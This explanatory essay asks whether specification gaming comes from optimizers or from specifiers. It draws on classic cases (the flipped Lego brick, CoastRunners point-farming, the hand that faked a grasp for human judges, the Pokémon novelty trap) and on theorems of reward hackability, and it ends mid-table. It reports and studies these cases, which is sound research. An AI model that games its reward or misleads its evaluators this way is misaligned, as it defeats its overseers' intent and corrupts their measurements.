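# Does specification gaming reveal a property of optimizers or of human specifiers?

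## The two readings and how to tell them apart

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated measure of success without achieving what the people who chose the measure wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, compares it to a student who gets marks by copying a classmate's homework without learning the material. The term is used in AI research, where many programs improve by trial and error against a numerical score. When the program is a language model, researchers more often call it "reward hacking".

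Researchers have collected cases of specification gaming for years but disagree about what they show. One reading is that the people who wrote the score were hurried or careless, and that better work would have prevented most of the problems. The other is that optimization itself is at fault and will find loopholes no matter who writes the score.

Most of the classic cases come from two families of methods. In one, reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) receives a numerical reward as it acts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a home robot that might get positive reward for bringing a mug nearer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, and $J(\pi)$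 is the expected return over many runs, which the algorithm uses to rank policies. Training alternates between estimating $J$ for the current policy and changing the policy to increase $J$, so the agent's behaviour matters only through its effect on $J$.

In artificial evolution, an experimenter scores a population of candidate designs with a fitness function, keeps the best, copies them with random changes and repeats this for many generations. The fitness function is often a simple quantity that seems to capture success. One group of the 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes cases where what the experimenter asked for differed from what the experimenter thought the request meant.

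The optimizer is the procedure that searches for high-scoring behaviour. The specification is everything that determines what counts as success: the reward or fitness function, the training environment, the rules and, for an AI agent that writes code, often a verifier, which is a program that checks the work and awards the score. The specifier is whoever writes the specification, whether a student, a company team or another program. The intended objective is what the specifier wants, written down or not, and the score is a proxy for it. Proxies are hard to avoid because, as Dharna and colleagues point out, the real goal may be achieved too rarely for an agent to learn from it, or may be hard to state exactly, as with a suitably polite tone. An exploit is a behaviour that scores well on the proxy but misses the intended objective.

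### The robot that flipped the brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The obvious reward gives 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. This matches the goal well, but the arm learned nothing from it because random movement almost never ends in a stack. The team therefore turned to reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps. In the published version, the agent receives 0.125 while its fingers are close to the brick, 0.25 while it grasps the brick, and 1.00 once the stack is complete. The program counts the brick as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, based on the paper's reasoning that only a brick in the arm's grip can be that high.

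At some point in the design work the agent started flipping the brick over. The program was measuring height from the wrong reference point on the brick, and Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face. Turn the brick upside down and its bottom face is on top, so the arm collected the grasping reward with no grasp. (Their essay makes it sound as if more height meant more reward. In the published reward the grasping payment is fixed and depends on clearing a threshold.)

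Popov and colleagues mention two other failures from the same work. In one, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking. In the other, it kept holding the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The finished system stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

### The case against the specifier

On the specifier reading, the flipped brick is an ordinary bug. Somebody chose the wrong point on the brick, noticed, and fixed it. Krakovna and colleagues blame "misspecification of the intended task, rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) go further in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, arguing that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly blame an agent that has correctly optimized a flawed score.

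Published reward functions for self-driving cars are also evidence that specifiers skip easy checks. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher. That check takes a little arithmetic, and an error of that size suggests that nobody had done it. All eight research groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

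The most confident version of this reading extends it to much stronger AI systems. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a 2019 exchange among AI researchers, Yann LeCun, who had directed AI research at Facebook, argued that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and incompetent to leave out a way of adding new terms when bad behaviour appears. He added that if AI systems became clever enough to defeat human attempts at writing objectives, people could build equally powerful systems to write them. On the specifier reading, then, people may make mistakes, but the mistakes are correctable, and care, money and better tools will make them rarer.

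### The case against optimization

The DeepMind essay that attributes specification gaming to misspecification also makes a strong, short argument that it depends on the optimizer. Krakovna and colleagues write that even when the misspecification is slight, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer meant. If that is right, a specification that worked well enough with one optimizer can fail with a better one, even though nobody has changed it. The essay concludes that the skill of specifiers has to keep up with the skill of agents.

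Dharna and colleagues grant that one may be tempted to blame the designer of a reward function. Their answer is that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, and that a new objective deserves distrust even after extensive testing. They report, among other cases, an agent that found a trick in the dungeon game *NetHack* which earlier algorithms had missed in the same environment. (Victoria Krakovna is an author of both works, so they are not two independent witnesses.)

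That expectation is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers would also have formed it if every loophole had been avoidable and most people wrote rewards the way the driving researchers did. It shows that loopholes are common, which both sides accept.

In the 2019 debate, both sides used the same fact as evidence. LeCun cited Facebook's decision to stop maximizing clicks as proof that people can change a bad objective once problems surface. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that the change proved the opposite, because a company with enormous resources had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people.

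"Optimization causes gaming" can mean two things, and the evidence for each is different. The weak optimizer reading is that if a gap exists between the proxy and the intended objective, enough search will find it. The strong optimizer reading adds that there is always a gap. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) contains an early form of the strong reading, that an error-free reward function is nearly impossible for any reasonably complex real-world task. Yoshua Bengio, summarizing Russell's position in the 2019 debate, described the worry that some gap will always remain and that a sufficiently powerful AI could exploit it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates theorems about proxies that support the strong reading, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that distortion is inevitable when an evaluation covers only some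 of the things that matter.

A defender of the specifier reading can accept the weak version, that enough search finds every gap, and conclude that specifiers should leave no gaps, or none that matter. The two readings disagree about the strong version, that there is always a gap, but much still depends on the gap's size. The strong version is true whether the best available proxy loses one percent of what the specifier wanted or all of it. The weak version can't be tested until it states a search budget, because whenever a search finds nothing, one can always say that it was too short.

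### Why "which is the cause?" has no answer

Specification gaming requires a gap between the specification and the intended goal, and a search that finds it. In the Lego case, if the reference point is corrected, flipping the brick earns nothing, however long training runs. If the reference point stays wrong but the algorithm is too weak to learn to turn the brick over, the flip never happens. Removing either condition prevents the gaming, so both are causes in the ordinary sense, and it makes no sense to ask which one is really responsible.

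We can ask how much a rectangle's area changes when its length changes. Similarly, we can ask how much specification gaming changes when only the optimizer gets stronger, when only the specification gets better, and when both improve together, as they do in practice.

A hypothetical example shows why the last question needs its own answer. Suppose a specification contains 10 exploits, and a training run has a 5% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that the run finds at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$ with $p=0.05$ and $n=10$, or about 40%. If a stronger optimizer raises $p$ to 0.3, the chance rises to 97%. If the specifier instead removes eight exploits and $p$ stays at 0.05, it falls to about 10%. Each change has a large effect on its own, so each camp could find support for its reading by testing only one of the changes. With both changes the chance is 51%, which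 is higher than the original 40%, but it would be only 30% if the specifier had removed nine exploits instead of eight.

The arithmetic also leaves out the possibility that a run finds an exploit but doesn't settle on it, because another behaviour earns more reward. On the published Lego rewards, a grasp earns 0.25 per time step and a finished stack earns 1.00. If the same values were in force when the flipping appeared, a perfect optimizer would have earned more by stacking the bricks. The flipping would then have come from a search that stopped too early, and more search would have reduced it. But when an exploit outscores the intended behaviour, more search entrenches it. Whether stronger optimizers game more therefore depends on how often exploits outscore the intended behaviour, which only experiments can settle.

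### What each reading predicts

The table compares the specifier reading with the strong optimizer reading and includes repairs. Repairing a verifier or environment is called hardening, which means changing it so that known or likely exploits no longer score.

| Test | Specifier reading | Strong optimizer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger optimizer, same specification | Little change if the specification was careful | Gaming rises, through exploits that weaker search missed |
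| Better specification, same optimizer | Gaming falls close to zero | Gaming falls, then levels off above zero |
| Both improve | Gaming becomes rarer | Gaming persists or grows |
| Repair of a known exploit | A few repairs are enough | New exploits replace the old ones |
| Different optimizers on one task | All fall into the same few holes, and one repair stops them all | Stronger ones find further holes, which remain after the repair |

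The last row is easy to misread. Dharna and colleagues note that reinforcement learning and artificial evolution often arrive at similar exploits, and they reasonably conclude that gaming is not peculiar to one algorithm. But a flaw in the specification would produce the same pattern, because any competent search would find it. The two readings differ on what happens after someone fixes the flaw. Language models add a further complication. In the two-player games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), the rate of cheating depended mainly on which model was playing. Models differ in ability, but also in how their makers trained them to treat rules, so a gap between two models is not necessarily an effect of optimizing power.

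Collections of anecdotes cannot fill in this table, however long they grow. Krakovna's original list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, includes clear hacks and leaves out merely poor solutions, and nobody keeps a matching list of specifications that optimizers never gamed. Without that second list, we cannot calculate a rate of gaming or tell whether it went up or down. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) similarly objects that most known cases were observed after the fact, and describes an environment with a deliberate gap of known size.

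A controlled test can show no gaming because the agent learned nothing. This happened in the Lego work, where the plain stacking reward produced no gaming because it produced no learning. When Popov and colleagues started training runs from points along a successful attempt, the arm learned to stack with the same plain reward and no shaping. A gaming rate therefore means little without the success rate. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, wrote rewards for 20 robot-hand tasks. Agents gamed 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's. A further 21.2% and 12.6%, respectively, gave the agent no useful learning signal and so could never show up as gamed, which means the gaming rates alone don't establish that URDP is the better specifier.

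## What can be proved about optimizing an imperfect objective

Whether there is always a gap between the proxy and the intended objective is partly a mathematical question. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare two reward functions: $R_1$, which captures what the specifier really wants, and $R_2$, the proxy. Each ranks policies by expected return, $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

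$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. If no two policies in the set under consideration are related this way, the pair of rewards is unhackable. The definition involves two rewards, an environment and a set of policies, but no optimizer.

Their illustration is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. Suppose the proxy rewards only a clean attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no higher-scoring choice of rooms is worth less to the owner. (The robot can still earn full marks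 with a filthy kitchen. Unhackable only means that a higher score never comes with a worse result.)

Small changes in what the owner wants can undo this. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner and the proxy gives 1 for each, the pair is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5 to the owner. A specifier who has only a rough idea of what a clean kitchen is worth can't tell which case applies.

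### Why almost every proxy fails the test

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If a policy can instead clean each room with some probability, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which passed the test before, becomes hackable. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, nine days in ten, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The first has the higher average proxy score (0.9 against 0), but the second is worth more to the owner (1 against 0.9).

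Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same return).

The reason is geometric. A policy has visit counts $F^\pi(s,a)$, the expected number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$ (a situation the agent can be in), with later visits counting for less. Expected return is a weighted sum of these counts, $J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$, so the visit counts of policies with equal return lie on a flat surface whose tilt depends on the reward. If two rewards give surfaces with different tilts, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. The argument only requires that the set of policies under consideration include one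 that can be changed slightly in every direction without leaving the set. The set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic policies both meet this condition, so the problem is not confined to bad or highly random policies.

This theorem is the best mathematical support for the strong optimizer reading, but it is weaker than it looks. It covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and it counts every reversal, however small, including the robot owner's loss of a tenth of a room. It also counts reversals that no search would find. Skalse and colleagues point out that a policy that scores terribly at dishwashing but solves climate change makes the pair hackable, though it shouldn't worry anyone because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find it. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Yet they also conclude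 that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", which is more than the theorem establishes.

### Finite sets and faulty simulators

If only finitely many policies are available, they are isolated points, and there may be no policy in the region where two rewards disagree. Skalse and colleagues concluded that every finite set of policies has a proxy that is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies always lie on one line. If A is better than B, a proxy can rank A above B, which makes it equivalent, rank B above A, which makes it hackable, or tie them, which makes it trivial. With a third policy off the line, a proxy can tie two of them and still rank the third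 correctly.

The proof works in roughly the same way. It starts with the true reward and changes it gradually until the first pair of policies ties. The resulting proxy is almost a copy of the true reward, so a specifier would need to know the true reward to write it. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a blog summary by one of the paper's authors, acknowledges that the finite result is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice".

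A specification also includes the training environment, which is often a simulator with errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the corresponding result for simulators. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two versions of how the world responds to actions. If the set of policies has room to vary in every direction, and the two versions are neither trivial nor equivalent, then some policy does better than another in one version and worse than it in the other. A finite set of policies does not guarantee that an unhackable, non-equivalent pair of simulators exists. In one small task with three policies, there is no such pair because all simulators rank the policies identically.

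The same paper then allows small reversals, and the result becomes much kinder to the specifier. Let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ measure how far apart the simulator's and the real world's probabilities for the next state can be (0 is a perfect match and 1 is total disagreement). Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the number below 1 by which each further step of delay shrinks a reward. The agent's effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead matter to it, is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Simulator and reality never disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions as long as the horizon is at most

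$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and a simulator error of $\delta=0.01$, the horizon can be 11 steps. If the specifier cuts the error to 0.0001, it can be 101. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate therefore allows a horizon only about nine times as long, but the specifier's effort still puts a provable limit on the damage.

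### A fault that a specifier can rule out

Reward shaping, the extra reward for intermediate steps that went wrong in the Lego work, has an even better guarantee. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved it in 1999. Their rule is to give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, which says roughly how promising the state is, and to pay only for changes in it. A move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

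$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose an agent can walk back and forth between A, with potential 0, and B, with potential 10, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going to B earns $0.9\times10-0=9$. Going back earns $0-10=-10$, which is discounted to $-9$ because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns nothing. If the specifier instead gave a reward of 9 for each arrival at B, an agent that walked back and forth forever would collect a discounted total of $9/(1-0.81)$, or about 47.

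On any path of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, and the extra rewards add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, single steps around a loop may still earn positive rewards, but no policy can increase its total by looping. When runs end, the specifier also has to set the potential to zero in every final state. Every policy that starts in the same state then gets the same extra amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy does not change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the whole ranking of policies stays the same. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the shaped reward is equivalent to the original, so it falls under one of the two exceptions to their theorem.

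The guarantee holds for any potential, including a badly chosen one. Under a potential-based reward, the Lego arm that would not let go of its brick would have gained a bonus for grasping, lost a little of it with each further step of holding, and lost the rest on release. Even with the mistake about the brick's reference point, which would have earned the arm a bonus for an upside-down brick, stacking would have remained the best policy. But a poor potential can slow learning, so a search that stops too early could still settle on flipping.

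*Robusta* (2021) also restates the converse from the 1999 theorem. For any extra reward that does not have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no optimal policy under the shaped reward is optimal under the original one. A specifier who adds such a reward may still get a policy that is optimal under the original reward in a particular task, but has no general guarantee.

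Specialists have lost the guarantee while trying to extend it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one, and that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the optimal policy. Behboudian's group proposed a repair that gradually shrinks the extra rewards during training. This episode can be cited for either reading, since experts on this exact fault made a mistake and other experts corrected it seven years later.

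Potential-based shaping adds terms to a reward without changing which policies are optimal, but it does not correct an original reward that is wrong. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* uses this kind of shaping so that the deliberate flaw in its reward remains the only gap between proxy and goal.

The available guarantees about the original reward itself are narrower. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a flawed proxy and a reference policy, for example one that follows simple rules. They train a policy on the proxy, collect preferences between its runs and the reference policy's runs, add a correction to the reward, and repeat. They prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy.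 The repaired reward is then unhackable, but only relative to a set containing those two policies. The proof also assumes that the preferences are error-free, that runs are judged in a particular way, which the paper describes as a strong assumption, and that every pair of runs is compared. The method therefore gives a careful specifier a useful lower bound on the outcome, but no guarantee about policies that were not compared.

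### When the score leaves something out

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang make the more ambitious claim that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They adapt a 1991 economics result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several duties shift effort from duties that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. The AI version rests on five axioms.

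| Axiom | Content | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-dimensional quality | An output has $N \geq 2$ qualities that matter | The task |
| Finite evaluation | The evaluation captures only $K < N$ of them | The specifier's limits |
| Effective optimization | The agent moves effort toward whatever the evaluation rewards | The optimizer |
| Finite resources | The agent has a fixed amount of effort, $B$, to divide | The optimizer's limits |
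| Combinatorial interaction | Tools that work together add new qualities to check | The task, as the agent gets more tools |

The main result uses only the first four. Quality $i$ is worth $w_i$ to the specifier and earns $r_i$ in the evaluation. The agent behaves as if a measured quality were worth $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$ and an unmeasured one only $(1-\lambda)w_i$, where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives its behaviour. Effort improves each quality, with diminishing returns. Under these conditions the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the specifier would want, normally puts in less, and always achieves less than the best possible total result.

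Suppose two qualities are equally valuable but only one is measured, with $w_1=w_2=r_1=1$. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. The specifier prefers a 50–50 split, which yields a total of 14.1. With $\lambda=0.5$ the agent splits its effort 80–20 and the total is 13.4, a loss of 5%. With $\lambda=0.9$ the split is 99–1 and the loss is 23%. The evaluation is the same in both cases, so in this model the specifier's omission creates the distortion and the strength of the optimizer's response determines how severe it is.

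The proof depends mainly on the finite-evaluation axiom, which is an assumption. Wang and Huang consider it undeniable because, they argue, a short evaluation signal can't represent a higher-dimensional quality without loss. They apply this even to an evaluator that judges the whole output and returns one number, which they treat as the worst case, with $K=1$. But in their own model the specifier's goal is also one number, the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i q_i$ of the qualities $q_i$. If an evaluator reported that sum, an optimizer couldn't game it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out more generally that a single score can perfectly represent the ordering a particular task needs, so compressing many requirements into one number does not prove that hacking must occur. The proof needs some quality the specifier cares about to add nothing to the score. This is very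 often the case, but it is a fact about specifiers and their budgets. Wang and Huang allow that an evaluation could cover everything in formal verification, where a program checks a mathematical proof, but they consider that unrealistic for general AI.

The fifth axiom supports a second result, about agents with many tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds at least one quality to check, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 100 tools bring at least 5,050. Ten checks per tool could cover all 55 qualities for 10 tools, but at most 20% of the qualities for 100 tools. Coverage falls toward zero as tools are added unless the amount of evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang call evaluation on that scale practically unsustainable. They may be right, but the conclusion depends on this forecast of how much evaluation specifiers will do.

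They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate, so that a better evaluation might no longer help. If true, this would strongly support the optimizer reading, but the proof is incomplete.

### How much search finds an exploit

None of these results gives the probability that a particular search ends in an exploit. Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting bad policies by how likely the optimizer is to encounter them, and a toy model can show what that would involve.

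Suppose an optimizer draws candidate behaviours at random and keeps the one with the highest score. One candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, and every exploit scores higher than all honest work, so a search that finds an exploit always keeps one. The chance of finding an exploit is again $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is now the share of exploits and $n$ the number of candidates. The table gives the result for several search sizes, with two variations.

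| Candidates searched | Exploits are 1 in 1,000 | Exploits are 1 in 10,000 | Exploits are 1 in 1,000, but better honest work is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 57% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 37% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

In the basic case, a search of 10 candidates finds an exploit about 1% of the time, a search of 1,000 about 63% of the time, and a search of 10,000 almost always. A specifier who had tested a few dozen candidates would probably have seen nothing wrong. If the specifier improves the specification so that only one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, ten times fewer than before, a search of 10,000 again has a 63% chance of finding one. The chance depends almost entirely on the product $np$, so gaming rises or falls according to whether search grows faster or slower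 than specifications improve.

The last column differs only in assuming that one candidate in 10,000 is honest work that scores higher than any exploit, as in the published Lego reward. Gaming rises with search at first, because exploits are easier to find, and then nearly vanishes once the search is large enough to find the better honest solution.

The toy model assumes that candidates are independent draws from a fixed pool. Real optimizers concentrate on whatever has scored well, so they can reach an exploit far sooner than random sampling would if partial versions of it also earn reward. They can also miss an exploit if no partial version of it is rewarded. A more capable optimizer may draw from a different pool, with more good solutions and more clever exploits in it. The model also assumes that a cleanup removes exploits evenly, but specifiers tend to remove the ones they have seen,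 which are the common ones, and each further tenfold cleanup probably takes more work than the last. Finally, the model allows a specifier to reach $p=0$, where there is no exploit for any amount of search to find. Experiments that strengthen the optimizer on a fixed specification can show which column a real task resembles.

### Where the gap comes from

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes this literature as finding that the gap widens as optimization gets stronger, and that the gap is a property of the proxy, unrelated to the optimizer's intent. The claim about the proxy fits the definition of hackability, which compares two rewards without reference to intentions. The claim about widening does not follow from the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which makes no assumption about the path an optimizer takes. The widening claim holds in Wang and Huang's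 model as $\lambda$ grows, if the score omits something, but fails in the last column of the toy example.

The theorems therefore support the optimizer reading conditionally. If a proxy leaves something out, or ranks some exploit above honest work, optimization can turn that fault into bad behaviour, and in some models it must. Most of the theorems assume the fault exists. The impossibility theorem instead proves that a reversal exists wherever a proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, without showing that the reversal is large or that anyone would find it. The shaping theorem shows that a specifier can avoid even small reversals in one part of the reward.

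Whether a specifier could write an equivalent reward for a whole task depends on what the intended objective includes. The Lego team's plain stacking reward exactly matches the goal "stack these bricks". If the robot's owner also cares about the table, the wiring and the people nearby, the same reward is a proxy for a much broader objective, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that a narrow task reward and a reward for broad human values will invariably be hackable. Defenders of the specifier reading tend to have the narrow objective in mind and defenders of the optimizer reading the broad one, so the two sides can accept every theorem here and still disagree about whether the stacking reward matched the intended objective.

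## How the faulty specifications in the classic cases were written

Arguments about specification gaming rely on a few famous cases, and people who retell them rarely mention who chose the score or what it was for. There are first-hand accounts of four of the best-known cases: a boat race, a dungeon game, a simulated robot hand and a Pokémon player. These accounts give some idea of whether better work on the specifications would have prevented the gaming.

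### Scores borrowed from games

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players usually try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for completing the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. No boat could have scored as much by completing the course normally.

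The game's designers wrote that reward as a score for human players, and OpenAI adopted it for an internal benchmark of how well learning systems play racing games. Clark and Amodei explained that they had expected points to be a good guide to the informal goal, which was to finish the race. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers who trained agents on a standard collection of Atari games also conventionally used the in-game score as the reward.

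Using the game's own score as the reward also saved work. OpenAI trained the agent through Universe, a platform that connected AI agents to existing games and websites. Universe launched with a thousand environments, hundreds of them ready for reinforcement learning, and Clark wrote on the blog of the games site Kongregate that the company had spent "the past few months" building it. Writing and testing a separate reward for each of several hundred games would have been a large project in itself.

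Even after this discovery, OpenAI again defined reward as the increase in game score for a later platform. *Gym Retro* mentions "numerous examples" of games in which the agent farmed points and ignored the mission, and *Retro Contest*, by Hesse, Schulman and colleagues, shows an agent that slipped through the walls of a level to score more. By then OpenAI knew the risk and accepted it. Clark and Amodei had already given a reason, which is that imperfect, easily measured proxies often work well.

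The organizers of the 2021 NetHack Challenge also borrowed a game's score, but with more thought. To win NetHack, or "ascend", a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organizers ranked entries first by number of ascensions, which was the intended objective, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. No entry got close to ascending, so they all tied at zero ascensions and the median score decided the order.

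Hambro and colleagues defend the score with a sample of 20,000 games in which players ascended, where the average was 6.98 million points. They grant that score and ascension don't match perfectly, since a player can ascend with as few as 12,200 points and some experts try to keep their score low. The organizers also ran the game and the contestants' programs in separate software containers to prevent score tampering.

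The sample is flawed because it covers only people who won. Winners score highly, but a high scorer isn't necessarily on the way to winning, especially at the level of the 2021 programs. The best entry had a median score of 5,300, less than half the lowest score a winner can have.

The ranking rewarded caution. To encourage general skill, the organizers made every entry play both strong and weak types of character, and teams found that they gained most by protecting the weak ones. Many kept their characters near the top of the dungeon, away from dangerous monsters. A player who doesn't explore runs out of food, which probably explains why so many characters starved. To save evaluation time, some programs ended a game once they had enough points.

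Dharna and colleagues describe these as agents that learned to "camp" on early levels, but learning algorithms were only partly responsible. Programs with hand-written rules took the top three places. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, and then descended quickly. People wrote that rule, which may also be sensible play, since a stronger character survives longer further down. Hambro and colleagues describe "intentional restriction" to the top levels and teams that pursued score at the expense of progress. So contestants competing for $20,000 in prizes did much of the searching for points themselves.

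Hambro and colleagues suggested a new measure for future competitions, perhaps based on achievements along the way. BALROG, a 2025 benchmark, has a similar measure that uses records of human games to convert a player's dungeon level and experience level into a probability of eventually ascending. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) adopts this as its main measure of human-like progress, but the reward in its NetHack task is still the change in game score. The new measure might also fail if agents were trained on it. A person who reaches a deep level usually has a strong character, but an agent rewarded for depth could run for the stairs without developing one.

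A stronger optimizer would probably have kept circling in CoastRunners but tried to win in NetHack. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon scores higher than any normal race, so a better optimizer has more reason to circle. In NetHack, even the lowest-scoring win earns more than twice the champion's median score, and an average human win earns over a thousand times as much. A program good enough to win would have had every reason to leave the upper levels, unless some endless way of farming points outscores a win. We can't tell whether one exists from a competition that no program won.

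### One camera angle and one threshold

The simulated hand case came from an attempt to avoid hand-written rewards. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had a person watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the one closer to the goal. A program fitted a reward function to many such choices, and the agent trained on that function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the team wanted to avoid simple proxies for complex goals, which can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour.

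In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover in the camera's line of sight, where it looked as if it had taken hold. The judges saw the scene from a single viewpoint, where a fake grasp looked as good as a real one, so the agent had nothing to gain from learning the harder skill.

The method allowed for random mistakes by the judges, but not for consistent ones. Its technical paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, assumes that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons. A misleading camera angle produces the same mistake every time, so more comparisons from that angle only strengthen the program's prediction that the illusion deserves reward. The team added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

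The Pokémon case began as a project by one programmer, Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, eventually for the equivalent of 50,000 hours of play, according to GamesRadar+'s *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*. An agent in this game may take tens of thousands of actions before it achieves anything that obviously deserves a reward, so Whidden added a bonus for seeing something new. The program stored shrunken images of past screens and rewarded the agent whenever a new screen differed from all of them by more than a set threshold.

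In Whidden's account, which Dharna and colleagues quote, the bonus got the agent out of the starting room, but it then stopped in a part of the first town with moving water, flowers and characters. The animations kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn reward much more easily by watching them than by travelling to the next town. Whidden raised the threshold, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

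Researchers already called this trap the "noisy TV" problem, for which Dharna and colleagues cite a 2017 paper. A specifier who knew that literature might have expected the flowers to distract the agent. But Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap required the combination of a novelty bonus, random animations and an agent that sees raw pixels, so reading the reward function alone would not have revealed it. Later researchers had similar trouble with the same game. *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents exploited particular shaping rewards in experiments that varied the training set-up.

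### Four kinds of fault

| Case | Who wrote the measure, and for what | Check | Repair | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
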